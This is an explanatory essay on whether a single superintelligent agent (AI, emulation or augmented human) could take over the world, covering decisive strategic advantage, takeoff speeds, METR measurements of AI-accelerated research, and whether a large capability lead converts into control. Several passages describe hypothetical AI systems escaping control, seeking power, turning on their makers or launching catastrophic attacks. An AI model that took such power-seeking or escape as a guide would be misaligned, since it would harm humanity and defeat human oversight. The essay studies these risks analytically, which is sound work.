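# Could one superintelligent agent take over the world? How copying, ownership and the origin of its goals change the risk

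## What the question is and the terms it uses

Whether one superintelligent agent could take over the world is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence and, more recently, in international relations. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it favours, so the word covers a person, a machine and a group that acts as one. In the simplest case, one agent is far more capable than all other people, in a world otherwise like the present one. States still have armies and nuclear weapons, firms still own factories and data centres, and nobody else has a mind of comparable power. The danger depends on whether such an agent could gain control over everyone else and whether it would try. The answers may differ between a machine and a human raised to the same level of capability.

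The usual reason for taking the case seriously is a comparison with other animals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to their brains rather than to muscles or claws, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of how they build a new kind of mind. The comparison is therefore a reason to look closely at the case, but it settles very little.

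### Superintelligence, decisive advantage, singleton, takeover

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains that matter, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, so a person could in principle be one. He also warns against describing a superintelligence with a number such as an IQ score, because even if we knew that a future system had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

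The definition compares the agent with human performance in each domain. An agent could outperform every individual person at every task and still face eight billion people acting together against it, with all their equipment. The definition leaves open whether the agent would be superior to all of them combined, though the word "superintelligence" makes it easy to assume that it would.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals combined if it chose to. In Bostrom's wording, the advantages must suffice for complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the state of the world, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short EA Forum reference entry. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much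 harder than destroying it, because only a ruler has to be safe from every existing and future attack.

The third term, "singleton", describes the world afterwards. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine that stays almost invisible and only enforces a few background conditions. Bostrom also counts a moral code so widespread and self-enforcing that the whole world acts on it. A singleton can contain a great variety of independent people with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

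A takeover is narrower than a singleton. It means that one agent gains control of the world and the rest of humanity cannot reverse it. Every lasting takeover produces a singleton, but a singleton can also form through treaties and consent. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown over history from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. His forecast includes singletons formed by consent, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. Because a takeover must be irreversible, a conqueror whose empire breaks up when he dies does not count. Bostrom suggests that a future singleton might last indefinitely if surveillance and similar technologies allowed it to stop every internal challenge before it grew.

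### Having the advantage and using it

An agent can hold a decisive advantage without using it. The standard example is the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale recounts that several hawks, some of them senior officers, argued for a preventive war while the advantage lasted, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead. It is uncertain whether the American lead was decisive, because the United States never tested it. The arsenal was small at first, and the Soviet Union had recently survived enormous losses.

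Pimpale prefers a definition that includes the agent's willingness to use a method, because a method it would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. Whether a weapon is decisive may therefore depend on who holds it. His example is a disease engineered to kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it, but a democratic government would not consider it.

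The example shows that ability depends partly on which methods an agent is prepared to consider. It still seems better to separate ability from willingness when comparing agents, because a machine and a human with the same powers may differ mainly in what they are willing to do. A definition that combined the two would obscure that difference by calling both "advantage". Ability then means that an attempt would succeed by some route, whether or not the agent would take it.

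### Who the agent might be

The superintelligent agent could be an artificial system, an emulation or an augmented human. An artificial system is a program whose goals and abilities come from training or deliberate design. An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. It would start with that person's memories and character, but it could be copied and paused like any other program. Bostrom calls the dangerous version a "transcending upload", a biological mind moved to a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. An augmented human is a biological person whose intelligence has risen far above the human range.

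Writing about takeover is mostly about the first kind, but Carlsmith says the case for extreme caution in creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, human or non-human. Biological agents may not become as capable, though. Carlsmith lists some of the brain's limits: neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and the whole organ runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside the skull. Most of these limits don't apply to computers. Comparing a machine with a human "raised to the same level" therefore means imagining a human with abilities that a living brain may never reach. The comparison is still useful because it separates the danger that comes from great ability from the danger that comes from being artificial.

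A person who commands an obedient superintelligence is also a candidate. For the question of takeover, this case is closer to that of an augmented human than to that of an artificial intelligence, because a human decides whether to act. That human's goals come from evolution and upbringing, but their power to carry out the decision is far beyond human. The same questions about motives apply to both cases, such as whether the person wants to rule, what would hold them back, and what they would do afterwards.

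The commander resembles an augmented human only up to a point, because the commander's power lies in a separate machine that other people can steal or cut off from electricity. Pimpale asks how long someone would need to control such a system to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours or the leaders of a coup in a few days. This question doesn't arise for an augmented human, who can't be separated from the ability. The machine's obedience may also be less reliable than it looks. A commander who approves plans without being able to understand them is relying on the machine's goals, and if the machine stops obeying altogether, the case becomes one about an artificial agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same distinction for states. A country that gained a decisive advantage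 through superintelligence could place itself at the top of the international order, but if the superintelligence escaped control, it might take that place itself.

### How likely, and how bad

How likely a takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions, though people often conflate them. One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a further premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone could accept the first premise and doubt the second. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states may never solve.

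A bad singleton would be so serious because nothing outside it could correct it. When a single state ruins its economy or turns on its people, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours provide a model for reform. Bostrom points out that none of this would happen if one bad ruler governed the whole world.

An AI can also do great harm without taking over. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) therefore introduces a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to threaten human society with catastrophe but may be much less than an AI would need to rule it. In one of Sotala's cases, an AI acts too early and launches a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people. An AI might also turn on its makers to gain room to act on its own, or protection against a stronger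 AI, rather than to take over the world.

A comparison of two agents needs to consider both how likely each is to take over and how bad its rule would be, because the agent more likely to take over may not be the one more likely to rule badly. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of taking over and would rule disastrously in half of those cases, while another has a 20% chance and would rule disastrously in a tenth of them. The second agent is twice as likely to take over but is less dangerous, because its overall chance of causing a disaster is 2%, compared with 5% for the first.

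### The chain from a lead to a takeover

The likelihood of a takeover breaks into three factors:

chance of takeover = (chance that one agent gets far ahead) × (chance that it is then able to take over) × (chance that it then tries)

The word "then" means that each factor is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. Estimating each step on its own and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer, because whatever produced one step also changes the odds of the next.

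Multiplying average probabilities can misstate the risk of a takeover, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose technical progress is equally likely to be explosive or gradual. If it is explosive, there is an 80% chance that some agent gets far ahead, and a 70% chance that an agent that far ahead is able to take over. If it is gradual, the chances are 10% and 20%. Averaged over the two cases, both chances are 45%, and multiplying them gives about 20%. But if an agent has got far ahead, the odds are eight to one that progress was explosive, so the chance that the agent is able to take over is about 64%. The correct product is therefore 45% times 64%, or about 29%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk by nearly a third in this example, and with other numbers it could overstate it.

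The last factor invites the same mistake, but it is harder to notice here. Hardly anyone alive is trying to conquer the world, partly out of decency and partly because they know they would fail. An agent that could succeed doesn't have the second reason, so the behavior of people who had no chance is weak evidence of what it would do.

Carlsmith's argument is also a chain, with six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%. Those figures do not apply to the present question, because he counts the combined effect of many AI systems seeking power and says he is less focused than others on one actor coming to dominate the world. The chain above excludes cases where many agents disempower humanity but none of them dominates. It also excludes failed attempts, including the premature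 attack that Sotala describes. It therefore covers only one particular disaster, and the total danger from very capable agents is larger.

If the agent is software, copying can widen its lead and provide the workers it needs to turn ability into control, though a stolen copy could give a rival the same ability and shrink that lead. Copying affects the third factor only through whether the copies would act together. Ownership affects all three factors, because the owner decides how much computing power the agent gets, can limit its reach or shut it down, and may also be the one who decides to attempt a takeover. The origin of the agent's goals mainly affects the third factor and how bad the result would be. Two ideas dominate the dispute about those goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence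 is the claim that power helps with most goals, so most capable agents have a reason to seek it.

### Where the question comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". By Pimpale's account, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than humans at designing still more intelligent machines, and that this cycle could continue until machines were far more intelligent than people. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether this would happen inside one project, as Yudkowsky thought possible, or across a whole economy of competitors, as Hanson expected. Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and most of the vocabulary still in use. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports the usual summary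 of the original picture, in which a single AI, built by a single project, goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and so gains a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues write that, as of October 2026, many expect artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. Programs that write code already play a crucial part in building new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the early stages of the loop Good described.

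## Could one agent get far ahead of everyone else?

The argument that one project could get far ahead builds on the loop Good described, in which machines that are good at research help build better machines. A project that entered the loop slightly before its rivals would improve a little faster than they did, which would speed up its research again. A head start of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. The rapid rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence is called "takeoff". People disagree about how long it would last and how many projects would go through it at the same time.

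*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop in which AI improves AI into three stages. First, more capable AI does more of the research. Second, this work adds to the total research effort, which also needs computing power for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces more capable AI. A weakness at any stage can limit the loop. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI programmers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round makes the next one quicker, even with a fixed stock of chips.

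A made-up example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes four months. Ten doublings take about 18 months if each takes 20% less time than the one before, but more than eight years if each takes 20% longer. Only the first case is an explosion, although AI helps with the research in both.

A rival might start four months later and follow the same accelerating path. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is twice as capable as the rival. When the leader finishes its tenth, the rival has finished five and is partway through its sixth. The leader is then about 26 times as capable, even though the rival is still exactly four months behind.

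### How much a lead in time is worth

If ability doubles at a steady rate, the conversion from time to ability is simple:

ability ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table applies the formula to three doubling times. The one-week figure is an illustration and comes from no measurement.

| Doubling time | Ability ratio from a 4-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
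| 4 months | 2 | 40 months |
| 89 days | about 2.6 | about 29 months |
| 1 week | about 170,000 | 10 weeks |

To be 1,000 times as capable as its nearest rival, a project needs a lead of about ten doublings in ability. At present rates, that is more than two years, but if ability doubled every week, it would be ten weeks. So a lead of a few months could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the field is moving.

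The doubling times of four months and 89 days come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's "time horizon" is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in the original chart. In January 2026, METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024.

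The formula requires a measure of ability, but METR measures the length of tasks. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as capable in any general sense. Even within software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

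METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

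The table illustrates how leads and doubling times interact. Readers can't use it to work out how much more capable one company's model is than another's, let alone whether a ratio of 1,000 would be enough to rule the world.

### The case for gradual, shared progress

Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that improvement would come from a whole economy of competitors. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, but his argument about competition doesn't depend on that guess. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist case, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and adding new ones.

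Christiano mainly argues that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they build the good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would change the world almost as much. So by the time one project has a system that improves itself very quickly, other projects should have systems that improve themselves somewhat less quickly, and those systems would already have transformed the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even that would be extremely fast by historical standards.

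Two cases count against Christiano's view. One is nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden jump in destructive power and which he accepts as the biggest exception to the pattern. The other is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build rockets. If AI development went through a similar step, the first project past it might face no serious competitor. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make every model as useful as they can, so they would be unlikely to leave such a large gain for one lucky project to find. This seems a good answer as long as many companies are already looking for the missing ingredient.

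Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slower takeoff to end with several comparable powers, because competitors would have time to catch up and commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems to others.

Sceptics also argue from how power is distributed in cases we can observe, which requires no theory of how AI improves. A few people hold much of the wealth, a few firms much of the revenue, and a few nations much of the military strength, but it is rare for any one of them to hold more than 80% of the total. Sceptics say we should expect the same among AI agents unless there is a special reason to think AI is different.

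This is a reasonable starting point, but the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of cases. Biological species are at least as natural a comparison, and one species holds nearly all the power among them. Firms and nations also compete in a world where people change jobs, goods cross borders and methods leak, so laggards can learn from leaders. Comparing AI projects to them assumes that the projects will keep learning from each other in the same way.

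### Kokotajlo's reply, and where it went wrong

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted the gradualists' premise but argued that a single leader could still emerge. He estimated at least a 30% chance that, in a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, one project or one AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage if it chose to.

His evidence comes from war, where he measures strength with the Elo scale from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation was at least 400 points stronger than the entire world had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also estimates that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead gave that advantage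 at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a lead of roughly four months to three years should give it when everything moves ten to a hundred times faster.

This is open to historical objections. The German army of 1939, fighting in 1910, would have needed fuel, steel and spare parts that the world could not yet supply, so its tanks might have stopped running long before it conquered anyone. The United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons very roughly thirty years ahead of its opponents' and still suffered a political defeat.

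The leader's starting size also matters. Kokotajlo's figure of thirty years comes from great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. An AI project with a budget of a billion dollars a year in 2019 had about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income, and would need to double about seventeen times to match the rest. Cortés is a partial counterexample. He landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later, but he did not do so by growing faster than the Aztecs, so his case is more relevant to seizing power than to getting ahead.

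In Kokotajlo's model, one project can build up such a lead even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Every project can use all published discoveries, and each decides whether to publish its own, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most to work with. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

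He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research in a case where it supplies 90% of a project's new ideas.

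In the earlier illustration, if shared discoveries speed up both projects and the leader stays twice as capable as its rival, its lead is four months at the beginning. By the tenth doubling, that lead shrinks to about 16 days, because that is how long the doubling takes. To keep a four-month lead, the leader would have to become many times more capable than its rival, and it can't do that with ideas that everybody has.

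Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Even so, he believes that a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and that leads of this size are common today. He also thinks that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years might manage it. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work, and how much of that work it can keep to itself.

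A project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than one that sells them, and in an economy that grows very fast, an investor who was rich last year is soon poor relative to others. But a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works. A government can pay for a secret project out of taxes, which makes a state a more plausible runaway leader than a company. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano accepts that a major world power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war with ease, but he doubts that a company could.

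The laggards might also share their discoveries with one another and withhold them from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive lead. That is a fair point, but a coalition of many members who can overrule one another is very different from one agent that can do as it likes.

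### What the measurements show so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at the loop in operation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

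Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. People still direct that research and use the models mainly as assistants.

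The number is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

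OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a similar trend from a lower base. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains in seven months, but the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

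The main counter-evidence comes from the same sort of data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's chart and with AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either would imply. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and most of it can't be graded automatically.

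METR's own newest results support part of this complaint. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, according to Newsroom America, but the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so this weakness directly affects whether the loop can run without people.

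Based on the Anthropic report, Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, because the models already supply more useful labour than he had realised. His view changed less on whether progress would then keep accelerating. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which rules out the view that a lack of chips would prevent any speed-up. A shortage could still appear later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". METR foresaw no major bottleneck over the next twelve months, though according to Infobae it has little confidence in that finding.

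Christiano has since become far more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the reactions to METR's report, describes him as predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. This forecast doesn't imply that a single AI or project will leave all the others behind.

Most of this evidence concerns how fast the field is moving, which can increase without any one laboratory pulling ahead. If Anthropic alone doubled its speed, its lead would grow each year by a year of its rivals' progress. If those rivals' ability doubled every four months, the ratio of Anthropic's ability to theirs would grow eightfold each year. If all the leading laboratories doubled their speed together, a four-month lead would at best stay the same. OpenAI's figures suggest that Anthropic is not the only laboratory speeding up. The lower estimate of 1.4 for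 a wider set of laboratories might mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the rest, but it could equally reflect the choice of baseline.

There is better evidence of hoarding. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Although his reason is partly about safety, the discoveries that speed up research still stay inside the company, as they do in Kokotajlo's model. The most capable models also stay there for a while. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed. A real lead could therefore grow for months before outsiders saw it.

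Leaks, by contrast, would narrow the leader's advantage. In his original argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a project could keep its secrets for months or years. But in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says security experts at major AI laboratories have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the laboratories already. If so, the leader's discoveries reach at least one well-funded rival. That rival would still need the chips and the skill to use what it stole, so the leader might keep some of its lead.

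On this evidence, a lasting gap of ten doublings looks unlikely while several laboratories advance at a similar pace. It would become much more likely if research could run without people and one project reached that point some months before the others and kept its secrets.

### Why an augmented human would pull ahead more slowly

Selecting embryos would take a generation to raise human intelligence, and treating adults would take years. An augmented scientist could improve the method, so there is a feedback loop here too, but each cycle must wait for a child to grow up or a treatment to take effect.

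The formula for the ability ratio shows that long waits between generations limit how far a late starter falls behind. Suppose, as an illustration, that human ability doubled with each 25-year generation. A country that began five years late would face people about 1.15 times as capable as its own. If ability instead doubled every four months, the same delay would put the country behind by a factor of more than 30,000.

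The programme would also be hard to hide while the children grew up, because parents, doctors and teachers would know about it. A government that noticed exceptionally capable ten-year-olds abroad would have at least a decade to start its own programme before those children held positions of power. It might also use that time to build intelligent machines. A treatment for adults would work faster, but once it had visibly worked on one person, others would want it and some could pay for it.

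An augmented human could get far ahead in one jump if a treatment had an enormous effect on one person and nobody managed to repeat it. None of the historical cases above resembles this, so they offer little help in judging it. The person could also use the new ability to build an AI, and the lead would then grow at the AI's speed. An emulation would be similar to an AI from the start, because on faster hardware it could do years of thinking in months, and its makers could test a change to its brain without waiting for anyone to grow up.

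## Would a large lead in ability give power over everyone?

Suppose one agent becomes a thousand times as capable as its nearest rival. Other people still control the armies, farms, factories and power stations, and they can refuse to work for the agent or cut off its electricity. The agent has to use its ability to take control of these things, and people may notice while it is trying.

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence would succeed in taking over the world. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares reviewed the essay, but it was written independently of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the world as a larger chessboard. No human can beat the best chess programs, even when the programs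 run on a laptop. MIRI adds that the world would be harder to defend than a chessboard because it allows so many more kinds of move.

A superintelligent agent's chance of taking over the world depends on the resources it starts with and how quickly it can get more, as well as on its ability. Chess is a misleading guide in this respect, because both players start with the same pieces. The best chess program couldn't beat a beginner if it had only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

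### Other species and the sources of human power

Comparing humans with gorillas and chimpanzees suggests that the more intelligent species ends up in control. A common reply is that humans dominate other animals through culture and numbers, and a single human mind contributes very little. Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that one person without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

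Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that power depends on more than individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average 21st-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from the banks, telephones and trade that let millions of strangers work together. Without any of this, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". More intelligent animals also don't always control less intelligent ones; elephants, for example, have no obvious control over gnats.

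This seems right as history, but it offers less protection than it appears to. An artificial agent could read most of what people have written, so it would not start in the Stone Age. Grace's own guess is that AI systems would absorb this information and coordinate better than people do. Some knowledge is harder to get by reading, such as the skills apprentices learn by imitation or the design work behind a factory, which its owner may be unable to explain. The agent could hire people who have such knowledge or rediscover it by trial and error, but both take time. If it is software, it could also make up for its lack of numbers by running copies of itself.

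The species comparison is also weak because humanity would be better equipped than chimpanzees were when humans appeared. Chimpanzees had no writing, weapons or governments, while people facing a superintelligent agent would have all of humanity's accumulated culture, including any AI tools that still obeyed their users. Grace thinks the agent should be compared with people who have such tools. For example, a machine that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

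Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, they seek power, and they do things that no individual could. Yet few people expect one to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that a corporation consists of people, so human abilities limit it and human values guide it. A corporation whose staff were all machines would lack both restraints. The comparison still shows that an agent can be far more capable than any individual without being more capable than everyone else together.

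### Do more intelligent people have more power?

Grace finds little sign among people that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be somewhat more intelligent than their voters, but not dramatically, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become rich or famous through their minds do it by displaying intelligence, as writers and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich.

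The income figure is second-hand, and income is a poor measure of power. A more basic problem is that the figure measures what a common advantage is worth in a labour market, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person had an advantage that nobody else came close to. On the usual scale, about one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or more, which would be roughly 180 million people if that proportion held worldwide. None of them could use the advantage to rule the rest, because so many others have it too.

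A defender of the takeover argument can also say that humans are nearly identical in ability, so comparisons between them would barely show the effect of even a very powerful trait. Grace doubts this because human ability varies widely, at least in chess. About 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between random moves and amateur play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

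But the chess figures also support the other side. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. Much of a gap that large comes from practice rather than general intelligence, so we can infer little about IQ from it. It does suggest that an agent with the same margin in strategy or negotiation could win very consistently if it had enough resources to compete.

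Evidence from people could understate or overstate how much power an agent would gain from greater intelligence. The cleverest person alive still has one body, needs sleep, and can't master a thousand professions. An agent without those limits might do things that no amount of human talent allows, so its power could rise much faster than we would predict from human data. But greater intelligence may stop helping where there is little room for improvement, which Grace calls "headroom". Perfect play at noughts and crosses can't be improved, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. She expects much more headroom in contests, where it is enough to be better than the opponent, and in work where thinking speed is the main constraint. War and politics are contests, so a lack of headroom seems unlikely to protect us there.

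Grace's doubts apply most strongly to the systems she has in mind, which she defines as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". She thinks AI systems with about the combined ability of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted twentieth-century mathematician, probably couldn't take over, but systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could. MIRI imagines something closer to the second case, so she and MIRI disagree partly about how capable an agent to consider.

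### Research and weapons

MIRI asks the reader to picture at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each of them would do about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI expects them to win a war for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

Thinking is only part of research, though. MIRI concedes that a car 100 times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries 100 times faster, because the time in the shop would stay the same. The constraint is easy to write down:

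time to a new technology = (thinking time ÷ speed-up) + time for building and testing

Suppose a weapons programme needs eight years of human thinking and two years of building and testing. An agent that thinks at 10,000 times human speed would finish the thinking in seven hours, but the programme would still take two years. Thinking even faster wouldn't shorten that unless the agent also found a way to build and test less.

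MIRI thinks a large lead in ability would give an agent power over everyone. Software developers try several designs a day because tests are quick, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations so that they need very few tests. A very fast mind could plan every project the way space probe designers do. It could also prefer small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and reproduce faster than larger ones. This is plausible where scientists already know the underlying physics well enough to simulate it. Where they don't, the agent would have to wait for experimental results, as human scientists do.

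Grace's counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She concludes that an agent somewhat cleverer than a person might greatly reduce the effort one project needs, but wouldn't match the output of a whole society. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a single clever mind, but a weaker reason to doubt an agent that can do as much thinking as a hundred thousand people. Such an agent would still need someone to do the digging, refining and assembly.

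Pimpale notes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Carlsmith adds that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and that large-scale research or manufacturing is hard to hide. A new weapon may also fail the first time anyone uses it outside a test. Pimpale expects an agent to use the first technology that works rather than wait while its rivals catch up, and expects the first ones it reaches to be ones people can already foresee. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before they existed, although he had the mechanism wrong. Governments may therefore have some idea of what to watch for, but Pimpale also includes "unknown unknowns" in the list of possible routes.

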